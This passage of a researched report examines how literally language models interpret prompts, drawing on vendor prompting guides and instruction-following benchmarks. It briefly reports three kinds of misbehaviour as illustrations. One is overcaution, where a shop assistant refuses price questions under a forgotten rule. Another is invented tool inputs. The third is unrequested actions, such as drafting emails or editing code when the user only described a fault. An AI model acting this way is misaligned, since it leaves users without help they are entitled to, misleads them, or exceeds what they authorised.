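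The literal answer was the most common mistake in nearly every part of the test that recorded types of mistake. On short scenarios in English, it accounted for 95% of mistakes on indirect speech, 94% on irony and 48% on humour. Humour in Chinese was an exception, because models more often chose an ending unrelated to the joke. These percentages are shares of mistakes, not of all answers. The models answered 87% of the English indirect-speech questions correctly, so they chose the literal reading only about 13% of the time.

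Cao and colleagues compared models with people on 60 questions per language based on television comedies. In one, Mark says he is ready to go home, Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can take him home. The figures below, calculated from the study's accuracy and error rates, show the share of all answers in which models and people chose the literal option.

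| Kind of remark | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 24.8% | 6.5% | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| Hints like Mark's | 30.8% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Humour | 21.9% | 7.0% | 17.1% | 4.0% |

Literal answers also made up a larger share of models' mistakes than of people's on all three kinds of remark in both languages. The evidence is weaker in English, where the shares on irony were 54% for models and 45% for people, and the ten English speakers made only about 30 mistakes between them. The comparison doesn't include indirect speech, so it can't show whether models take hints like Dan's more literally than people do.

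The models' scores also vary widely around the averages, since four of the eight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best of the eight, did better than the native speakers on all three kinds of remark in English. It got 95% of the irony questions right, compared with 85% for the native speakers.

Prompting the models to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions before answering made literal answers a smaller share of their mistakes, while prompting them to reason step by step made that share slightly larger. On the short scenarios, the prompt about thoughts and intentions also made other wrong meanings a larger share of the mistakes, so avoiding the literal answer didn't always lead to the right one.

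### Filling a gap and overriding the words

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different skills. When Pia asks for "two blocks" without giving a colour, there is no literal answer to mistake for the intended one. The builder has to choose a colour, and the previous sentence suggests an obvious one. But "Perfect timing" already makes sense literally, so the listener has to reject that meaning before looking for another. Cao and colleagues suggest that models also choose literal answers because those answers share so much of their meaning with the remark.

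The models differ too. The block game tested three leading models from 2025, chosen partly because they noticed omissions, while PILAPS included several small ones. Gemini-3.5-Flash's strong results suggest that much of the literalness in the averages comes from weaker models. Developers can also make a model read prompts more or less literally, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7.

The office worker can therefore be fairly confident that a leading model will fill a gap when the rest of her request points to one answer. If she replies to its draft with "this sounds a bit cold", she is giving an opinion and relying on the model to infer a request. The best models will probably infer it, but she could type the request itself, "make it warmer", just as quickly.

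## Claude Opus 4.7 and more literal reading of prompts

How literally a model reads a request can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, on 16 April 2026 and called it "substantially better at following instructions". It warned, however, that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because those models had interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally". Anthropic advised users to adjust their prompts but didn't estimate how many would need changes.

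### How better compliance can surprise users

Suppose a shop's chat assistant has "Don't discuss prices" in its system prompt. The owner added the rule after the assistant quoted an old price, then forgot about it. When customers asked whether delivery was free, the old model ignored the rule and told them it was. The new model follows the rule and declines to answer. It is more compliant, but the customers are worse off and the owner doesn't know why.

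Old prompts probably contain many rules like this, because people tend to edit a prompt only until the results look right. A badly worded rule does no harm while the model ignores it, so nobody has a reason to fix it.

A model can therefore improve and still become harder to predict. Suppose the old model succeeds on 90 of 100 saved prompts and always fails on the same ten, which its users know about. The new model succeeds on 95, including those ten, but fails on five that used to work.

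| Forecast | Correct for the old model | Correct for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| It will succeed every time | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| It will do what the old model did | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Someone new to the assistant predicts its behavior better after the update, but an experienced user predicts it worse until they learn which prompts now fail. A benchmark would show only the rise from 90% to 95%. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that it took a few days to learn to work with the model effectively.

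Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide to the next version, describes a similar case in code review. Developers often tell a model to report only serious bugs. Opus 4.8 may follow this instruction more faithfully than earlier models, finding minor bugs but leaving them out of its report. Suppose a program has 20 bugs, five of them serious. An older model finds 12 and reports them all, so its recall (the share of real bugs reported) is 60%. A newer model finds 16 but reports only the five serious ones, so its recall is only 25%, even though it found more bugs and followed the instruction better.

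A colleague told to report only serious bugs would also leave out the minor ones. A reader of the prompt would therefore predict the newer model's behavior more accurately, and only people used to the extra reports would be surprised. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug with a severity rating, then filtering the list.

Some surprises come from other defaults that changed at the same time as the more literal reading. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), the model gives shorter answers to simple questions, uses tools less often and delegates less work to other agents. Anthropic also considers it better than Opus 4.6 at handling ambiguity. This is compatible with literal reading, because a model can follow explicit instructions exactly and still make sensible choices when a prompt leaves something unspecified.

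### "Can you suggest some changes?"

A user who asks Claude "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may get a list of suggestions when they wanted Claude to edit the code. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, gives this example and recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

Taken literally, the original question is about ability, and the answer is "yes". Users want more than that, so even responding with a list of suggestions requires some inference. It is harder to tell whether "suggest" has its usual meaning or is a polite way of asking for edits.

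A reasonable colleague would use context outside the sentence. They would offer suggestions if the code belongs to someone else or the user is still deciding what to do. They might just make the edits if the user has asked the same thing three times that morning and accepted every change. In a shared document with tracked changes, suggesting and making edits hardly differ, because the user can accept or reject each edit.

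The cost of a mistake matters as well. Let p be the chance that the user wants edits, s the cost of having to ask again after getting only suggestions, and e the cost of dealing with unwanted edits. The expected costs are

edit: (1 − p)e

suggest: ps.

Editing is better when p is greater than e / (e + s). If unwanted edits are four times as bad for the user as having to ask again, the colleague should edit only when more than 80% sure that the user wants edits. If the user can undo the edits with one click, e may be no larger than s, in which case the threshold is 50% or lower.

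Anthropic leaves this choice to developers and offers two opposite passages for their system prompts. One tells Claude to make changes by default and, if the user's intent is unclear, to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed". The other tells it to give information and recommendations unless the user explicitly asks for changes. The same request can therefore lead to edits in one product and suggestions in another, even when both use the same model. Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they have to learn how each product behaves.

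Anthropic also recommends testing a prompt with a version of the reader's forecast, in which developers show it to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, Anthropic expects Claude to be confused too. This should catch vague prompts, but it can miss a prompt that is clear but doesn't match what its writer wants. For example, a colleague asked to suggest some changes would understand the request and suggest some, but a user who wanted the edits made would still be disappointed.

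### Guides to earlier and later Claude models

Claude models were becoming more literal before Opus 4.7. In a 2025 guide, Anthropic said it had trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations. Customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models might have to request it. For example, they could follow "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features as possible. The guide already included the example about suggesting changes, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

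Anthropic uses stronger terms in its guide to Opus 4.8, writing that the model doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user didn't make. Someone who wants a format in every section of a document should ask for it in "every section, not just the first one". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* has nearly the same passage.

The reader's forecast is most likely to fail when the model takes a prompt literally. An office worker who corrects the format of the first date in a report would expect a colleague to correct the others, but Opus 4.8 may change only the first. The model is also more literal at lower effort settings, which control how much work it puts into a response. Two people using different settings could therefore give the same version the same instruction and get different readings of it.

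Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has no section on literal reading. That alone doesn't show that Fable 5 is less literal, because the guide mainly covers differences from Opus 4.8 and might not mention a habit that hasn't changed. The guide does warn about the opposite problem, which is that Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Anthropic suggests telling the model to report what it finds and wait to be asked for a fix when a user is only describing a problem or thinking out loud.

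Other descriptions of Anthropic's models from mid-2026 also emphasise initiative. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the prompt doesn't cover something, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. A release note from the same month describes Claude Opus 5 as ["thoughtful and proactive"]. These are brief descriptions rather than measurements, and Anthropic still describes its latest models in general as trained to follow instructions precisely.

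### OpenAI's guides since GPT-4.1

OpenAI gave a similar warning a year before Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, that model followed instructions "more closely and more literally" than its predecessors, which inferred intent more liberally. Prompts written for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 was less likely to infer implied rules. But one firm, clear sentence was almost always enough to correct the model.

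OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives the example instruction "Do not include irrelevant information". GPT-4.1 might apply it too cautiously and leave out essential details, or include too much because the instruction doesn't define "irrelevant". The suggested replacement names the topic and lists what to exclude, such as personal anecdotes and side discussions.

The same guide includes a small test of how much rewriting an old prompt helps. The prompt, written for GPT-4, asks a judge model to choose the better of two answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people on 200 conversations.

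| Judge | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 77% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, rewritten prompt | 80% | 72% |
| Another person | 81% | 76% |

The old prompt worked slightly better on the new model than on the old one. Rewriting it added three points on the first turn and nothing on the second. With 200 conversations, differences this small could easily be chance. The test covered only one fairly explicit prompt, so it can't show how often vaguer prompts fail.

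OpenAI continued to describe its models as literal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 cautioned developers that the model was extremely literal and that vague or contradictory prompts could disrupt its reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes that model as interpreting prompts in a "literal and thorough manner".

OpenAI recommends shorter prompts for GPT-5.5, even though a more literal model might be expected to need longer ones. It advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model decide how to reach it, unless the exact steps matter. It also advises keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. A literal model told to "always search before answering" might search even when a customer only wrote "thank you", whereas a person would probably skip the search.

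The concern with GPT-6.2 Astra is that it may do too little. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and continue.

### Instructions that outlast their purpose

Literal reading is only one reason an old prompt can fail. Developers often add an instruction to correct a tendency of one model. If the next model doesn't have that tendency, the instruction changes behavior that was already fine.

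| Old instruction | Newer model | Possible result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | uses the tool too often | Anthropic |
| Check your work before finishing | Claude Opus 5 | checks too much, which takes longer and costs more | Anthropic |
| A long passage against bullet points and bold text | Claude Fable 5.1 | leaves out formatting that the content needs | Anthropic |
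| Detailed steps for doing the task | GPT-5.5 | gives mechanical answers | OpenAI |

In each case the instruction may have been useful when someone wrote it, but the newer model fails by following it. Anthropic advises people using Opus 5 to delete instructions that tell the model to check its own work, rather than reword them. OpenAI recommends starting again with the shortest prompt that works for GPT-5.5.

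A company that spelled out every detail for a literal model may have to remove much of it a few months later. Anthropic warns that skills (reusable sets of instructions) developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. The only reliable way for a company to find out which instructions to keep is to test its own prompts, which a general benchmark doesn't cover.

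### Published rules for reading a request

Developers also publish rules for how their models should interpret requests. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison compares the system prompts that Anthropic uses in its Claude chat app. The one for Opus 4.7 has a new section on when to act and when to ask. According to the prompt, when a request leaves out minor details, the user typically wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot to attach a file. If a tool could supply the information, Claude should try that before asking.

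Anthropic therefore released a more literal model and, in its own app's system prompt, told it to fill small gaps. People who use the app get both changes. Developers who build on the model write their own system prompts, so their users may get only the more literal model.

OpenAI's standard is in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Huryn quotes the December 2025 version as telling models to "consider not just the literal wording but the underlying intent". Huryn sees the two companies converging on models that are precise and also infer intent, with Anthropic starting from inference and OpenAI from precision.

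The guides only partly fit this account, because Anthropic was already stressing precision in 2025 and OpenAI still called GPT-5.5 literal after adding the sentence about intent. Both companies seem to want models that follow explicit instructions closely and use judgement about the rest, but they haven't settled the boundary between the two. A rule in a published standard also describes what a developer wants, which may not be what the model does.

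### What each way of reading costs

The main advantage of literal reading is control. Suppose a company uses a model to copy the due date from 10,000 invoices, some of which have none. A model that infers intent might fill in a likely date, such as 30 days after the invoice was issued. Some guesses would be right, but the company couldn't easily tell which dates were guesses. A literal model would leave a blank, which a program can find. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8's literalness for work like this, where developers have tuned their prompts carefully and want predictable behaviour.

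Literal reading can also produce nonsense when an instruction doesn't fit the situation. In OpenAI's example, a customer-service model is told that it must use a tool before responding, and it may invent the information the tool needs if it doesn't have it. This problem isn't unique to GPT-4.1. OpenAI suggests also telling the model to ask the user for whatever is missing. The developer has to anticipate the problem to add this instruction, whereas a new employee would ask without being told.

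Writing down every requirement also makes the list longer, and models are less likely to meet every requirement on a long list. It may still be worthwhile, since a literal model might otherwise miss requirements that a colleague would have taken for granted.

When a model infers intent, users can specify less, and the model can handle cases they never considered. But users can't see most of its guesses, and a wrong one may go beyond what they authorised. For example, a user who describes a fault in a program may find that the assistant has already changed the code. Asking the model to state its assumptions makes wrong guesses easier to catch, but only if someone reads them.

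Giving a reason can reduce the drawbacks of either approach. Anthropic compares "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given only the rule might still use other symbols that the engine can't read. With the reason, it can infer that it should avoid those too.

The office worker can usually fix a literal reading with one more message. If she asked for suggestions on her email but wanted a new draft, she can reply "make those changes". A company that uses the same prompt for thousands of customers may not hear about the problem until customers complain, so it has more reason to test its prompts before switching to a new version.

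## Long conversations and prompts from real use

A company can test its own prompts before it changes models, but most people have to rely on published scores. Whether those scores apply to everyday use depends first on what people ask for.

### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at about 29% and seeking information at 24%, which leaves roughly a quarter for writing.

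OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* sorts the same messages by purpose. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of them, wanted ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task in 40%, and expressed a view or feeling in 11%. IFEval's prompts are mostly requests for a piece of text, so they resemble the 40%.

Later data look similar. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the same three topics still led in 2026, although images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and the share in which users expressed themselves had grown from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The researchers recruited these users through a site for paid online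 tasks, so the figures don't describe whole countries.

These studies don't count constraints, so the share of everyday requests that contain any is unknown, though it may well be small. Someone who asks "What should I look for when choosing a health plan?" wants an accurate and useful answer but sets no requirement on its form. IFEval's checkers don't test accuracy or usefulness.

### Constraints in real prompts

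*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows what people require when they set constraints. Its tasks come from a public collection of a million conversations, many of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic language and anything not in English. A language model then estimated how likely each message was to contain constraints, and the researchers kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split each remaining message into separate constraints. This produced 7,523 tasks with 24,731 different constraints of eight types.

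| Type | Example from the study | Does IFEval test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | mention the puppy's black spots | only for particular words and symbols |
| Focus | consider character, rather than education, as a cause of low confidence | no |
| Style and tone | make the suggestions professional and encouraging | no |
| Persona | act as a yoga coach | no |
| Format | "Restaurant name: ... Description: ..." | yes, with other formats |
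| Length | no more than 150 words | yes |
| Quality | make sure the answer is not biased | no |
| Editing | change 75% of the words | no |

The two most common types, include or avoid and focus, are about content. IFEval tests mainly form and the presence of particular words.

Real prompts with constraints also tend to have more of them than IFEval prompts do, with an average of 3.25 in WildIFEval. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of IFEval prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, for an average of about 1.5. But Lior and colleagues kept only the messages most likely to contain constraints, so 3.25 is probably well above the average for everyday requests.

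A judge model graded the responses of 14 models. The strongest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. That looks much worse than IFEval, on which DeepSeek-V3 scores about 85%, but the number of constraints can explain nearly all of the difference. If misses are independent, a model that meets 90% of constraints would score

0.564 × 0.9 + 0.331 × 0.9² + 0.105 × 0.9³ ≈ 85%

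on IFEval, and 0.9^3.25, or about 71%, on tasks with 3.25 constraints. DeepSeek-V3 therefore seems to meet real users' constraints about as reliably as IFEval's. The estimate is rough, partly because DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge and judge models miss many failures.

Models were worst at following instructions about length, especially exact word counts, and best at those about focus. A user can therefore be more confident that an assistant will comply with a request to concentrate on the economic effects of a policy than with a request for exactly 300 words.

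Personas may also affect how well models follow other constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested whether models playing a role followed IFEval-style constraints. The models still followed constraints on titles and section labels fairly well, but did worse on constraints that competed with the content of the role. IFEval has no personas, so its score doesn't measure this effect.

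A high WildIFEval score doesn't guarantee a good response. One user asked for a 16-line poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but comes to love his family. The three constraints cover only the number of lines, the puppy's black spots and two lines of dialogue, so a poem in which the puppy runs away and never returns could meet them all.

### One constraint over 50 turns

WildIFEval covers only the first message of a conversation, but people often send more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 138,000 donated conversations with 825,000 turns, or about six per conversation (a turn is one message and its response).

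Multi-IF, an early benchmark of longer conversations, extended IFEval to three turns in 2024. The second and third turns each add a requirement, and the earlier ones still apply. Kutomanov reports that o1-preview's score fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third, and that all 14 models did worse with every turn. Because the requirements accumulate as the conversation gets longer, these scores can't show how much of the fall comes from length alone.

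In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) separated the two by testing some conversations in which the user sets one constraint at the start and never adds another. They took their constraints from the same million conversations as WildIFEval, such as "Write 2 paragraphs", "Don't use the word 'and'" and "All responses must be snarky". They kept 1,446 after removing constraints that didn't suit most tasks, that judge models couldn't agree on, or that small models usually met without being told.

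Another model generated daily schedules for 200 imaginary people and, for each person, 50 questions they might ask during the day. No question depends on an earlier answer. Combining the 200 people with seven ways of introducing constraints gives 1,400 conversations. The opening message makes clear that the constraint applies throughout, which real users often leave unsaid.

The researchers tested ten open models, including GPT-oss-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and several Qwen and Gemma models, and one proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Gemini did best overall. A response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in force. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

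| Constraints | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| One, set at the start | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Three, set at the start | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 11.5 | 22.7 |
| One at the start, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | 40.0 | 65.4 |
| Random additions and replacements | 9.0 | 27.2 |

Canaverde and colleagues summarise these results as drops of more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several. The first figure is close to Gemini's result and the second is close to the average for all the models, so the two aren't comparable. On average, one constraint lowered scores by 26 points and three lowered them by 38.

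The 65-point fall also needs careful interpretation, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. But once the third constraint arrived, accuracy dropped below that of conversations that had three from the start. Models therefore follow a set of requirements better when they receive them together, so a user with three standing requirements may do better to put them in one message.

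### How much to trust the SEQUOR figures

GPT-oss-120B judged the responses. The researchers checked it on answers that other models had written deliberately to meet or break a constraint, and it was right 93.6% of the time. It accepted 88.3% of the good answers and 0.7% of the bad ones. If these rates hold throughout a conversation, a true fall of d points in single-constraint accuracy would appear as

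(0.883 − 0.007) × d ≈ 0.88d.

The measured fall of 26 points would then mean a true fall of about 30. This correction is uncertain because ordinary responses are probably harder to judge than these deliberate examples, but a strict judge alone wouldn't produce a decline over time.

Truncating long conversations doesn't explain the decline either. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the researchers cut the earliest part, which could remove a constraint set in the first message. But in the conversations with random additions and replacements, every active constraint came from the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by an average of 27 points.

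Models probably fail less often in everyday conversations than these figures suggest. The researchers removed constraints that models meet by default, so a model that forgets its instruction will usually fail. In real use, models would meet many requirements, such as answering in proper English, even if they forgot them. Fifty turns is also about eight times the average conversation length in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. And the researchers didn't test the leading models of 2026, which may keep to a constraint for longer.

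### Losing track of earlier requirements

A model could do worse late in a conversation because a long history makes any instruction harder to follow, or because it loses track of earlier instructions. SEQUOR helps to tell these explanations apart because it includes cases where the user replaces an old constraint with a new one. In those cases, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, which suggests that a long history alone does not make a new instruction harder to follow.

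Models lost later constraints faster than early ones. At turn 50, average accuracy on a constraint from turn 41 was already 22.7 points lower than at the first turn, after only nine turns. Accuracy on a constraint from the start of the conversation took 49 turns to fall 26.1 points. A long history therefore also seems to shorten the time for which a new instruction holds.

Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which a user asks questions about images for up to 20 turns and occasionally adds a requirement, such as a limit on sentence length. Up to six requirements apply at once, and a program checks whether each response meets them. Averaged over three models, the share of requirements met fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average, more than the 17-point fall. The models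 could usually meet the requirements but failed to gather them from different parts of the conversation.

Repeating an instruction can help even without a long conversation. In a 2026 study by Mittal, which Kutomanov also describes, models had to meet IFEval's format constraints while doing another task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. As constraints accumulated, models met all of them much less often, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

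A person who agreed to write two paragraphs per answer may also forget by the fiftieth question, so the decline alone isn't very strange. But nobody tested people on these conversations, and a colleague could keep the rule in view on a note. A user can get a similar effect with an assistant by restating a requirement every few messages.

### A user who leaves after three misses

Real users also change their minds, switch topics and return to old ones. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with EvolIF, a benchmark whose conversations have no fixed length. Its 150 dialogues use topics from IFEval with the original constraints removed. At each turn, the simulated user continues a topic, starts another or goes back to an earlier one, and may add, change or remove constraints. Programs check nine of the 12 groups of constraints, and a judge model checks the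 other three.

The dialogue ends when the model misses at least one constraint on three turns in a row, on the theory that the user has run out of patience. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Turns before the end | Fully correct turns | Longest correct run | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 60.8% |
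| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 48.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 39.4% |

Robustness, which the researchers later called stability, is the share of correct turns in each dialogue, averaged over dialogues, so short, unsuccessful dialogues count as much as long ones. If every turn counts equally instead, GPT-5 gets 72.9% of turns right.

GPT-5's misses tend to come together. Suppose it had a chance q of missing on each turn, independently of the others. The average number of turns before three misses in a row would be

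(1 − q³) / (q³(1 − q)).

With q at 27.1%, that is about 68 turns, but GPT-5 lasted 19. This is to be expected because a difficult constraint stays in force from one turn to the next and constraints build up.

Jia and colleagues stress that models rarely recover from a miss. GPT-5 got the turn after a miss right 29% of the time, and no model did better. But the stopping rule lowers this figure, because every dialogue ends with three misses in a row, which adds at least two failed recoveries. GPT-5 missed about 5.2 turns per dialogue. Even if it had recovered immediately from every miss before the final three, its recovery rate would have been only about 53%.

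The simulated user also never says when a response is wrong, though most people would. The next message comes from the script either way, so the model has no sign that anything went wrong.

### Instructions from agent applications

Long instructions also come from developers of AI agents, which use tools such as search engines or code editors to carry out tasks. The system prompts these developers write often run to several pages. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. GPT-4o drafted user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, while IFEval's prompts average 36 words.

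The constraints differ as well. Some apply only under a condition, such as a requirement to include a keyword if the answer exceeds 100 words. Others specify how to call a tool, or appear only as examples for the model to imitate. Programs check some constraints, GPT-4o judges others, and the rest need both. To check an abstract's minimum length, for instance, GPT-4o finds the abstract and a program counts its words.

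| Model | All constraints met | Single constraints met | Conditional | Tools | Shown by example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 58.1% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 82.7% |
| o1-mini | 26.9% | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 58.5% | 35.1% | 43.2% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 87.0% |

Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of AgentIF's instructions completely. The models also met fewer than 60% of individual constraints, so length isn't the only reason for the low scores. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval and 58.5% on AgentIF. The number of constraints can explain WildIFEval's lower scores, but AgentIF's constraints must be either inherently harder for models to follow or harder to find in a long prompt.

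Models did much better with requirements shown by example than with conditional ones. A developer who wants a particular output format should therefore probably include a sample as well as a description.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seem to be no published AgentIF scores for the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably do much better, given how far scores have risen on other tests with long lists of instructions. However, in the more recent *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, none of 57 models got more than 15% right on tasks modelled on real users, who spread their requests over several messages and mix them with small talk. That benchmark tests tool use, so it is only indirect evidence about following stated constraints.

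### Do the scores predict users' results?

The most direct way to test transfer would be to check responses to real requests against the constraints in those requests, then compare the results with users' ratings or with whether their tasks succeeded. Such tests are scarce, and most published comparisons are between benchmarks.

Lior and colleagues compared how WildIFEval and other benchmarks rank models. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

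τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and a τ of 0 means that they rank as many pairs of models in the same order as in opposite orders.

| Benchmark | What it tests | τ with WildIFEval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.96 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.93 |
| IFEval | verifiable constraints | 0.90 |
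| HumanEval | programming | 0.87 |
| ARC-C | school science | 0.82 |

A τ of 0.90 means that IFEval and WildIFEval put 95% of pairs of models in the same order. A general-knowledge test predicts the WildIFEval order at least as well, so the correlation is not good evidence that IFEval in particular predicts how models handle real constraints. The 14 models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at everything, so nearly any two benchmarks would agree. The correlation can't show whether IFEval helps to choose between two leading models of similar ability.

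It also applies only to ranks. Two benchmarks can rank models identically even if scores run from 90% to 95% on one and from 40% to 50% on the other. A user who wants to know how often an assistant will do what she asks needs the actual scores, which a rank correlation doesn't provide.

*WildBench* comes closer to everyday use. Its 1,024 tasks were chosen from over a million real conversations, and each has its own checklist. But judge models, rather than the people who wrote the requests, still use the checklists to rate the answers.

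Models with similar IFEval scores differed widely on the SustainScore from Qi and colleagues, which is the closest evidence on task success. This gives reason to doubt that a small lead on IFEval means better results for users, although the constraints used for SustainScore were artificial too.

### When users can correct a miss

A benchmark usually counts a miss as final, but a person at a keyboard can reply "you left out the date". If an assistant gets a share s of requests right the first time, and a correction works with probability r, the share right after at most one correction is

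s + (1 − s)r.

Suppose first attempts succeed 90% of the time (s = 90%). If corrections work equally often, 99% of requests succeed after at most one correction. If corrections work only 29% of the time, like GPT-5's recoveries in EvolIF, the figure is 93%. For a simple omission, the true figure is probably closer to 99%, because the user names the problem and, in SEQUOR, a freshly stated constraint restored accuracy to its first-turn level. Meeting an exact word count may take several attempts.

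Someone has to notice a mistake before they can correct it. The office worker will see at once that her three-sentence email has no date. But the user of an agent with a 1,700-word system prompt usually can't see the prompt, so they can't tell when the agent breaks one of the prompt's rules.

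## What people expect a model to get right

The benchmarks described so far record what a model did, but not what people expected it to do. Expectations matter because people use them to decide which requests to give an assistant and which responses to check. Researchers have measured these expectations mostly with exam questions, which have clear right answers.

### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from the fact that nobody can try a model on everything, so people try a few questions and generalize. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but may conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The paper calls this the human generalization function. It takes one question and the model's response to it, and returns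 a person's belief that the model will answer some other question correctly.

They measured it with a survey:

1. A participant estimates the chance that a language model will answer a question correctly.
2. The participant sees how the model answered a different question.
3. The participant can then revise the estimate.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change one. They collected 18,972 examples.

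People generalized in ways that a program could learn to predict. On 492 new pairs, BERT rated a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60% for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right, and 64% for GPT-4 given ten examples. BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

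The participants judged unnamed models after a single answer, so the survey describes first impressions. Someone who has used an assistant for months may generalize differently.

### Same accuracy, different error rates

These beliefs affect which requests people give the assistant. Suppose the office worker has 100 requests, of which 70 look easy to her and 30 look hard. She gives the assistant only the 70 and does the other 30 herself.

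| Model | Accuracy on all 100 | Failures among the 70 | Failures among the 30 | Error rate she meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails mostly where she expects | 80% | 2 | 18 | 2.9% |
| Fails at random | 80% | 14 | 6 | 20% |
| Fails at random, but less often | 90% | 7 | 3 | 10% |

A benchmark made of all 100 requests would give the first two models the same score, but she would see seven times as many errors with the second. The third model fails half as often overall as the first, but she would still see more than three times as many errors with it as with the first. Because the second model's failures are random, she also misses out on more help. It could have done 24 of the 30 requests she kept for herself, while the first could have done only 12.

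A model can be worse to use than another even if it does at least as well on every question. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models always get arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, so its user learns to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees it solve the harder problems may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If she then asks equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

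### When mistakes are costly

To look for this problem in real models, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models, all now old. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

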